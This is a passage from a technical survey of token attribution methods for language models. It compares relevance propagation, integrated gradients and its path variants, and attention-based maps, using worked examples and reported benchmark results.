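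SmoothGrad has not worked well for language models. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on next-word prediction with LLaMa 2-7b and text from Wikipedia. They removed tokens from least to most important, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output, where higher is better. Random scores gave −0.07, input times gradient 0.18 and SmoothGrad −2.22. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the poor results to noisy gradients, but they also write that noise is pronounced in vision transformers and not visible in large language models. Averaging away noise may therefore not address the main problem. The backward pass may instead distort the scores systematically, in which case it needs different rules.

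### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, an early method with such rules. DeepLIFT compares every neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network, so a word can get a score even where the gradient is zero. The scores sum to the change in output between the reference input and the real one, as *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains. Computing the scores takes one forward pass for each of the two inputs and one backward pass.

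The evidence for DeepLIFT on transformers is discouraging. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah et al., 2026) used maps from translation models to guide the attention of a smaller model. Maps from DeepLIFT and input times gradient improved its translations less, and less consistently, than attention maps did. But the difference may partly reflect how easily a transformer can use each kind of map, since the most helpful maps were also the ones another transformer could best reproduce.

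Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the explained score, calls it relevance, and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the embeddings. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a requirement known as conservation. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

R(i) = sum over j of [z(i, j) / sum over k of z(k, j)] × R(j)

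Here z(i, j) is the contribution of input i to neuron j. If a neuron with relevance 10 received 4 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevance 8 and 2. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Input times gradient follows an implicit rule of this kind, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used this fact to find out where it goes wrong. One culprit is LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged. But input times gradient measures precisely the effect of scaling a vector up or down, so almost no relevance gets through. The fraction that does is

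ε / (ε + variance)

where ε is a small constant that models add for numerical stability. With a variance of 1 and ε of one millionth, about one millionth of the relevance remains. The individual products do not vanish. They cancel when added up, which may be one reason why the L2 norm did so much better than the mean in Zaman and Belinkov's test.

Attention heads are the other cause. The value vectors and the attention weights both depend on the tokens, and input times gradient assigns credit through both. Ali and colleagues proved that this changes the total credit whenever the scores that determine the attention weights are correlated with the content of the tokens, which is likely because the model computes those scores from the tokens.

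Their remedy is to hold the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor constant during the backward pass. Both steps then become linear, and the ordinary rule applies. In code, this means ignoring the gradient of those quantities and then running input times gradient as usual. The prediction doesn't change, and the method still needs only one forward and one backward pass.

Ali and colleagues tested each change separately and found that most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm rule. On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, they started from a blank text, restored the words from most to least relevant, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class recovered. Input times gradient scored 0.847, the attention rule alone 0.855, the LayerNorm rule alone 0.907, and both together 0.908. On longer reviews from IMDB, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than input times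 gradient.

Conservation is still approximate because the constant terms (biases) in linear layers absorb some relevance. *Revisiting LRP* adds that LRP methods for transformers leave out the encoding of each token's position, so they lose the relevance of a word's place in the sentence.

Conservation also doesn't guarantee a faithful map, since a method could give the whole score to the first token and still conserve it. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) applied similar corrections to vision transformers and extended them to other nonlinear steps so that, in theory, the whole score is conserved. In a removal test on four image datasets, this raised the average result of input times gradient only from 37.0 to 38.1, and on X-ray images the result fell.

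### Relevance through the softmax

A word can matter because it changes where the model attends, even if its own value vector contributes little. Ali and colleagues' rules treat attention weights as constants, so they assign the word no relevance for this effect. AttnLRP accounts for it by splitting the relevance of each product of attention weight and value equally between the two. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the scores that produced the weights, and from there to the queries and keys.

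The softmax rule is

R(i) = x(i) × [R′(i) − s(i) × sum over j of R′(j)]

where x(i) is an attention score before the softmax, s(i) the resulting weight, and R′ the relevance that arrives at the weights. Suppose that a head looks at two tokens with scores 2 and 0, so that their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If relevance of 3 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the first score receives 2 × (3 − 0.88 × 3) = 0.72 and the second receives 0.

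Achtibat and colleagues assign the other 2.28 to a hidden bias rather than to any token, because a softmax over N tokens gives each a weight of 1/N even if its inputs are all zero, so part of its output does not come from the input. They count this relevance as preserved, but the token scores no longer sum to the explained score. When they tried earlier rules that force the whole amount onto the tokens, some scores reached 10¹⁵ and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

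Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that AttnLRP, too, is input times gradient with a modified backward pass. Their version ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the token scores sum to | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Nothing in particular | 1 forward, 1 backward |
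| Input times gradient | The explained score, if the model is linear and has no constant terms | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad, m copies | Nothing in particular | m forward, m backward |
| DeepLIFT | The change from the reference input | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | The explained score, minus the share of biases | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| AttnLRP | The explained score, minus the share of biases and the softmax | 1 forward, 1 backward |

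Relevance propagation takes little compute, which makes it practical for large models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses it to trace language models' failures on realistic benchmarks, starting from the difference between two logits. But a new architecture may need new rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by attaching rules to the basic operations that software records for computing gradients, instead of to whole layers.

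In the LLaMa 2 test described above, AttnLRP scored 10.9 and Ali and colleagues' rules scored 7.9, both far ahead of plain gradients. But You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, object that AttnLRP's maps depend on how a model is programmed. Take x₁x₂x₃ = 24 again. If x₁ and x₂ are multiplied first, splitting relevance in half at each product gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If x₂ and x₃ are multiplied first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The order changes neither the function nor the effect of removing any one input. You and colleagues confirmed the problem in two small networks without a softmax that computed the same function in a different order. The networks' AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79. The order is fixed when comparing words within a single model, but the example shows that the split is partly a convention.

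You et al. also measured how well the attributions from both sets of rules correlate with the effect of masking one token at a time in BERT. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for the rules that hold attention weights constant and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

The better choice seems to depend on the model. Arras and colleagues, some of whom also developed AttnLRP, tested how highly each method ranked the subject of the verb in natural sentences derived from Linzen and colleagues' data. They applied each method to the difference between the model's scores for the verb form it predicted and the other form. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81, against 0.53 for Ali and colleagues' rules. On GPT-2 small, Ali and colleagues' rules did better, with 0.71 against 0.63 for AttnLRP. Input times gradient was at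 chance on GPT-2 small and only a little better on Llama. The gradient norm scored highest of all the methods on BERT base, at 0.72, but only 0.37 on Llama, where random scores gave 0.33. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ so much, since they share most of their components.

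## Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method measures the gradient at many points between the real input and a reference input that represents the absence of information.

### A saturated example

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that has a single input:

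f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output therefore equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At the actual input x = 2, the gradient is 0, so input times gradient gives a score of 2 × 0 = 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients multiplies the distance between the reference input x′ and the real input x by the average gradient between them:

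score(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here ∂f/∂x(i) is the gradient for input number i, and α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average of the gradient along this straight line. A computer approximates it with a limited number of steps. With x′ = 0 and four steps, each measured at its midpoint, the example gives:

| Step | x | Gradient |
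|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is exactly how much the output rose.

With so few steps, the score depends on where each gradient is measured. The original formula measures it at the end of each step, here at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Software usually sets the gradient of ReLU to zero at its kink, so the four gradients would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score only 0.5. More steps reduce this error. With a single step and a reference of zero, the formula uses only the gradient at the real input, which makes it identical to input times gradient, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out.

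Integrated gradients also removes the double counting in the earlier example, x₁x₂x₃ = 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, where input times gradient gave each input a score of 24. If we multiply all three inputs by α and raise α from 0 to 1, the gradient for x₁ is 3α × 4α = 12α². Its average over that range is 4, so x₁ scores 2 × 4 = 8. The other two inputs also score 8, so the scores add up to the output of 24.

### The algorithm for a sentence

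To explain the lead of "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the procedure is:

1. Choose a reference embedding for each eligible token, and leave all other tokens at their real embeddings.
2. Choose the number of steps m, for example 100.
3. For each k from 1 to m, move all eligible embeddings k/m of the way from their reference to their real values. Run the model on the result, then run a backward pass from the lead.
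4. Average the m gradient vectors of each token.
5. Multiply each token's average gradient, number by number, by the difference between its real and reference embeddings. Add up the products over all embedding dimensions to get the token's score.
6. Compare the sum of the scores with the change in the lead between the reference input and the real input. If they are far apart, increase m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5 percent of the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, but they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested 100 to 1,500 steps and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. At 500 steps, one map takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes, compared with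 one of each for input times gradient.

The name "integrated gradients" covers many calculations. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compared eight versions, combining two choices of score to explain, two reference inputs and two step counts. Some attention-gradient methods integrate over attention weights instead of embeddings.

### Four axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justified integrated gradients mainly with axioms, which are properties they thought any attribution method should have. They distrusted experiments because they found no test that could separate the possible causes of a bad result. For example, if a model's output barely changes after someone removes the top-scored features, the problem may be the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural input created by the removal.

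The first axiom, sensitivity, requires a nonzero score for a feature if the real input and the reference input differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Input times gradient violates this axiom in the saturated example. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on.

Implementation invariance requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function, however their programmers built them. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two networks:

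f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g. You et al. criticize AttnLRP for the same dependence on implementation, objecting that its maps change with the order of multiplication.

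Linearity means that if a score is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the sum of their maps with the same weights. A contrastive map is therefore still the map for "are" minus the map for "is", provided both use the same reference input.

Completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The proof takes two lines:

sum over i of score(i) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x′ + α(x − x′)) · (x − x′) dα

= ∫₀¹ (d/dα) f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα = f(x) − f(x′)

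The first line adds up the scores. The second uses the chain rule and then the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the integral of a rate of change is the total change. This requires that the output has no jumps along the path and has a gradient at almost every point on it. The output can have a few kinks, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example in which the whole path lies on a kink and the scores do not exist. In this example, the output is the larger of two inputs, and both inputs grow from 0 to 1 together.

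### What the uniqueness results assume

Many methods satisfy these axioms. A path method averages gradients along a path, straight or curved, from the reference input to the real one. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. If both claims held, anyone who accepted the axioms would have to use integrated gradients.

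They took the first claim from a theorem about cost sharing, which divides the cost of a project among its users. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that the theorem does not apply to neural networks. The theorem assumes that the cost starts at zero, changes smoothly and never falls when demand grows, and that nobody pays a negative share. In a language model, adding a word can lower the score being explained, and a word such as "cabinet" may need a negative attribution.

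Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if moving any input from its reference value towards its real value never lowers the output, no input may have a negative score. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are path methods whose paths never move an input back towards its reference value, and averages of such methods.

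This still leaves a wide choice of methods. The Shapley value, for example, switches inputs from their reference to their real values one at a time and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with real values of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

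Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need further axioms to single out integrated gradients. In one version, they consider only methods with a single path that never doubles back, and require that interchangeable inputs be treated equally and that scores stay the same when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They also offer other sets of axioms, but think it unlikely that any one attribution method is best for every purpose. Their theorems assume the reference input has already been chosen, although that choice can change the scores completely.

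### What counts as the absence of a word

A linear function shows the effect of the reference input on its own, because its gradient is the same everywhere and the path makes no difference. The earlier example was

f = 2k₁ − k₂ + c₁ − c₂ + 0.5

with "keys" = (1, −1) and "cabinet" = (2, 3). With a zero reference, "keys" scores 3 and "cabinet" scores −1. Suppose that the reference for both words is instead a mask token with the embedding (0, 2). "Keys" now scores 2 × 1 − 1 × (−3) = 5, and "cabinet" scores 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1. Both maps are complete. "Cabinet" makes "are" less likely than a zero vector would, but more likely than a mask token would.

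The usual choices for text, most of which the Bau Lab page lists, compare a word with quite different things:

| Reference | What stands in for the word | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | An embedding of all zeros | It is not a valid token |
| Padding token | Filler that makes texts equally long | Its embedding may lie close to particular words |
| Mask token | A hidden word | Most left-to-right models have no such token |
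| Average embedding | A blend of the whole vocabulary | The blend is not a word either |
| Random text | Unrelated words | The map depends on which text is used |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the reference for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so an embedding of length zero represents no importance. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in a map made with a zero reference. The paper suggests that zeros do not suit word embeddings and leaves open the choice of a better reference.

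*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps special tokens (the beginning and end markers and padding) at their real embeddings in the baseline. These tokens therefore score zero, and the words' scores add up to the whole change in the model's output.

Another recommendation is to choose a reference input for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) compared mask and padding tokens on this criterion in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*. For a text of 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 with only mask tokens and 0.80 with only padding. At 100 tokens, the figures were 0.07 and 1.12. But zero has no special meaning for a single logit, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the output is instead the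 difference between the logits of "are" and "is", zero means that the model has no preference between the two words.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) provides the clearest evidence of how much the choice of reference input matters. Enguehard used BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, three small masked language models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and measured comprehensiveness, here the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-scoring 20 percent of words are removed. On DistilBERT and the SST-2 reviews, changing the reference from padding to mask tokens raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.25 to 0.45, while input times gradient, which has no reference input, scored 0.11. The change raised comprehensiveness in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

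*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask embedding as the reference for a model trained to treat it as missing information. Left-to-right models usually have no mask token, and the paper notes that ordinary ones have no equivalent because they were never trained to treat zeros or padding as missing.

Liu and colleagues show a problem with using a zero reference in such a model. They combined integrated gradients with Semantic Scope and tested this on their earlier example of "Columbia" and "liberal". The combined method gave very high scores to the first tokens of the text, which obscured "Columbia". Gradients were large near the zero vector, where the inputs are unlike any real text, and these large gradients dominated the average. Liu et al. conclude that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models. Their evidence is one example, with scores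 based on the L2 norm instead of the usual signed sum, so the problem may be less severe in other settings.

Saturation can also remain a problem if the reference is poorly chosen. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) constructs a case in which the entire path lies in a flat region, so integrated gradients gives every input a score of zero. The same happens in the saturated example if the reference is 1.5 instead of 0. The output stays at 1 as the input goes from 1.5 to 2, so the score is 0. That is correct for a comparison between 1.5 and 2, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0.

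### Paths through vectors that are not words

The vector halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "keys" doesn't correspond to any word. The model never processed such vectors in training, so its gradients there may reveal little about how it handles real text. Three variants of integrated gradients therefore use a different path.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight path with one whose points lie closer to the embeddings of real words. Their algorithm starts at the input word and chooses one of its nearest neighbours. To get the next point on the path, it adjusts the neighbour's embedding so that every number lies between the corresponding numbers of the input word and the reference. It then repeats the search from the neighbour. The attribution is the sum of the gradient at each point multiplied by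 the distance to the next point.

With a padding reference, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.25 to 0.31 for DistilBERT on SST-2. Sanyal and Ren report better results than older methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. People who ranked the maps also preferred the new ones, though their rankings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The method's improvement over integrated gradients may not come from its careful search for neighbours. Sanyal and Ren also tried a version that picked words at random from the whole vocabulary. They compared the versions by how far the log-probability of the predicted class fell after masking the top-scored words. On DistilBERT, the random version achieved about nine tenths of the full method's improvement on one dataset and two thirds on another.

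Enguehard pointed out that integrated gradients changes every word at once, so the intermediate inputs can mean something quite different from the original sentence, or nothing at all. Sequential Integrated Gradients changes one word at a time and leaves the others at their real values. To score "keys", it follows a straight line from "The [mask] to the cabinet" to "The keys to the cabinet", and it does the same for every other word.

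Comprehensiveness on DistilBERT and SST-2 was as follows in Enguehard's experiments:

| Method | Padding reference | Mask reference |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Discretized Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Discretized Integrated Gradients did better than the straight path in all nine combinations with a padding reference, but worse in all nine with a mask reference. So its original advantage seems to depend on an unsuitable reference, and staying close to real words seems to matter less than Sanyal and Ren supposed. Sequential Integrated Gradients did best in seven of the nine combinations with a mask reference.

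The sequential method does well because it measures the effect of masking single words, which can be expected to help in tests that take words out. Completeness holds for each word separately, so the score of "keys", before a final rescaling, is the output for the whole sentence minus the output with "keys" masked. This is an erasure score, and two runs of the model would give it exactly, without any gradients. However, the scores no longer add up to the total change. In the example x₁x₂x₃ = 24, each input would again score 24.

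The sequential method is also slow, because each word needs its own path. Enguehard took about five days to explain BERT's predictions on 2,000 long reviews. Computing the erasure scores directly would need only one run of the model per word, plus one for the original text.

Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, by Sinha Roy and Kundu, also uses a path that passes near real words, but keeps it closer to the straight line. The method places evenly spaced points on the line, picks a nearby word for each, and adjusts that word's embedding as Sanyal and Ren do. It also replaces the padding reference with a mask token. On DistilBERT and SST-2, its comprehensiveness was 0.39, compared with 0.25 for integrated gradients and 0.30 for Sanyal and Ren's method.

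This comparison changes both the path and the reference token. The SST-2 figures for integrated gradients match those in Sanyal and Ren's paper, which used padding as the reference. With a mask reference, Enguehard's figure for ordinary integrated gradients was 0.45, higher than for the new path. The same is true in all six combinations of model and dataset that both papers cover. The papers' samples and models may differ somewhat, but the mask token could explain the whole improvement. These results are weak support for the Bau Lab page's recommendation of the uniform method for text.

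*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) tries to separate the effect of the reference from the effect of the path for images, where some methods use large generative models to create both. It proves that one ideal type of path is a straight line, so any difference between using that path and ordinary integrated gradients must come from the reference.

Bent paths are also harder to integrate accurately. The median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was 15 to 31 percent for Sinha Roy and Kundu, above the 5 percent that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan aimed for. The 2021 method had a larger gap, up to 110 percent. With the same number of steps, the uniform method took six times as long as integrated gradients. All three variants were tested mainly on small models that classify reviews, so their results may not hold for next-word prediction.

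### When the output jumps

Completeness can also fail on a straight path. The proof assumes that the output has no jumps, and mixture-of-experts models violate this assumption. In these models, a router picks which subnetworks (experts) process each token. As the embeddings move along the path, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump.

Gradients do not capture jumps in a function's output. Suppose that f(x) = x below 1 and f(x) = x + 1 from 1 onwards. The output rises from 0 at a reference input of 0 to 3 at the real input of 2. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients gives a score of 2. The score omits the jump of 1, and using more steps in the calculation does not fix this.

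Nguyen measured this effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, with a zero reference and 60 questions. The completeness error is the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in the explained score, as a percentage of that change. It can exceed 100 percent when a rough calculation overshoots. In the dynamic version, the router chose experts afresh at every step. In the fixed version, it kept the experts that it had chosen for the real input, and only their weights could change. The median errors were:

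| Steps | Dynamic routing | Fixed routing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | not stated |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With dynamic routing, more steps did not reliably reduce the error. Holding the routing fixed gave a lower error on all 60 questions at 50 steps, and on 57 of them at 200. Since the two versions differ only in how the router chooses experts, switching experts is very likely the main cause of the error. Nguyen also ran the same code on a linear model, where the error was below 0.001 percent, which makes a programming mistake unlikely. Smaller trials on two other mixture-of-experts models gave similar results.

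Fixed routing reduces the numerical error, though only to 17 percent, and it changes what the map explains. At the reference input, the model now uses experts that its router might never choose there, so its output can differ from the normal one and the scores then divide up a different total. In the terms of the attribution contract, the routing is now among the things held fixed.

Large errors can have causes other than switching experts. Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, by replaying the order in which it had filled in the text. The base version's error fell from 97 percent with one step to 18 percent with 256. A version trained to follow instructions still had an error of 13 percent with 2,048 steps. The error in this model mostly shrank with more steps, so much of it was probably ordinary numerical error.

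### Completeness as evidence of faithfulness

A map with an error of 47 percent can still contain some information about what a model relies on. Nguyen tested the maps for the mixture-of-experts model in two ways. Deletion removes tokens from the highest-scored down and measures how quickly the target word's score falls. Insertion adds them back in the same order and measures how quickly the score recovers. The rankings from integrated gradients beat random orders for 91 percent of the target words under deletion and 78 percent under insertion, though random order is a weak baseline.

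A larger completeness error only weakly predicted worse results. The error's rank correlation with a map's advantage over random order was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Rejecting every map with a large error would have discarded many useful rankings.

Reducing the error does not improve the rankings much either. When Enguehard raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 on BERT, the average error fell from 0.30 to 0.06, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. Sanyal and Ren cut the error of their method from 4.9 to 1.9 percent by adding points to the path, but their masking test results became slightly worse.

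*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for functions with continuous gradients, the completeness error is exactly the numerical error in the integral for the total. It does not depend on how the scores divide that total among the tokens. Swapping the scores of "keys" and "cabinet" would make the map wrong without changing the sum. Errors in individual scores can also cancel, so a small completeness error does not guarantee that each score is accurate.

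A method can also make the sum correct by design. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a change in probability among a model's layers and credits each step with the observed change in output at that step. These changes always add up to the total, even with one step, so completeness cannot be used to check whether there were enough steps.

Of the other axioms, implementation invariance rules out scores that depend on how the model is programmed, and dummy rules out credit for inputs that the model ignores. Neither determines which reference input is appropriate, and Nguyen cites a proof that complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing on some tasks. Satisfying the axioms is therefore not evidence that a particular map is faithful.

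The completeness error is still worth reporting because it shows whether the sizes of the scores can be taken literally. If the error is 47 percent, a score of 3.4 for "keys" and a rise of 4.0 in the lead of "are" from the reference input don't justify concluding that "keys" accounts for 85 percent of the rise, even if it is the most important word.

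## Attention weights as an explanation

The model computes attention weights whenever it processes a text, so they don't require the reference input that integrated gradients needs, or its additional passes through the model, which often number in the hundreds. Because the weights are positive and sum to 1, they already look like an attribution map.

### Reading a map from attention

For the five-token text "The keys to the cabinet", each attention head produces a five-by-five table, in which row i holds the weights that position i gives to every position. A left-to-right model predicts the next word, "are", from the vector at "cabinet", so the map for "are" is the last row. A masked model predicts "are" from the vector at the mask token, so the map is that token's row.

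A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 such rows, so an analyst has to choose one or average them. An average can hide a single head that links verbs to their subjects. But anyone who looks through all 144 rows will probably find one that matches the grammar, whether or not the model relied on it.

How closely attention weights match a word's effect on the prediction depends heavily on the layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer on Linzen and colleagues' sentences to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. They averaged the attention weights over heads and compared them with blank-out scores, which measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes when an "unknown" token replaces a word. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five. In higher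 layers, the vector at each position already mixes information from many words, so attention to a word's position is no longer attention to that word alone.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input words. It takes into account the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so that each position keeps much of its old vector. If A is a layer's table of weights, averaged over heads, rollout uses

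Â = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I

where I is the identity matrix, which links each position only to itself. The halves keep each row's sum at 1. Rollout then multiplies the tables of all L layers:

R = Â(L) × … × Â(2) × Â(1)

Take a left-to-right model with two layers and only the tokens "keys" and "cabinet". "Keys" comes first and can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0) in both layers. Suppose the rows for "cabinet" are:

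| Layer | Attention to "keys" and "cabinet" | With the skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

The last row of the product gives the map:

keys: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

cabinet: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

Raw attention in the second layer gives "keys" only 0.2. Rollout adds what "cabinet" had already taken from "keys" in the first layer.

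In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with blank-out scores from 0.29 to 0.71. It helped little on a DistilBERT model that classified film reviews, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with input gradients. The correlation there was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

The equal split between attention and the skip connection is an assumption. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of each output vector came from other tokens and found that the share was well below half. If attention counted for a fifth instead of half in the example, the score of "keys" would fall from 0.37 to 0.16.

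Rollout also favours early tokens in left-to-right models. Credit that reaches the first token stays there, because that token attends only to itself. If the first layer's weights were repeated over 12 layers, "keys" would end up with 1 − 0.7¹² = 0.99 of the credit. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this restriction on attention, and advise correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to.

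### The same map for every foil

Raw attention and rollout use only attention weights, which the model computes before it turns the final vector into logits. Their scores for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" are therefore the same whether the target word is "are", "is" or "were", and subtracting the scores for "is" from those for "are" gives zero for every token. The scores are also never negative, so a score of 0.63 for "cabinet" could mean that the token supported "are", opposed it, or only made some verb likely.

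*AtMan* (2023) works around this by adding the target word to the end of the prompt and reading the rows at its position. This can give different maps for "are" and "is", but they show how the model processes a word already in the text, not why it predicted that word. On a question-answering dataset, rollout used this way had an average precision of 23 at finding the relevant text, compared with 74 for AtMan's own method, which alters attention. A more common remedy is to weight attention by the gradient of the score being explained.

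### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

Researchers first debated attention as an explanation using mostly recurrent models, which read a text word by word and carry information in a running vector. A typical model was a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier used it to make a prediction, so there were no heads or layers to choose between.

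In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) assumed that attention should agree with other measures of importance. They compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when a word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For BiLSTMs, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49, depending on the task. On short film reviews it was about 0.35, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly two thirds of word pairs. Attention's agreement with leave-one-out scores was similarly weak.

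In models that did not mix the words before the attention layer, τ between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. Part of this rise occurred because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant when they computed gradients, so each word's gradient in these models is multiplied by its attention weight. But agreement with leave-one-out scores, for which the model recomputed its attention weights, was also about 0.375 higher on average. Much of the disagreement in BiLSTMs therefore probably arises because each word's vector already contains information from other words.

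Jain and Wallace's other premise was that if attention explains a prediction, different weights should change it. They kept a trained model's word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights, which often barely changed the output. For each text, they then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In a negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a model had found evidence of diabetes in a patient's records.

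In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence of weak agreement but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained LSTM models to match the original predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible from the original's. On long film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1). Its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So a model can be trained to make similar predictions with different attention, but its attention could not be changed as freely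 as the search for each text had suggested.

They also questioned whether some of the tasks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, giving every word the same attention weight lowered F1 by less than 0.01. If a model hardly relies on the weights, it is unsurprising that changing them doesn't change its predictions.

To find out whether the original weights contained useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler classifier that processed each word without its context. On long film reviews, the F1 scores were:

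| Weights given to the simpler classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original LSTM | 0.905 |
| Weights from the model trained to differ | 0.700 |

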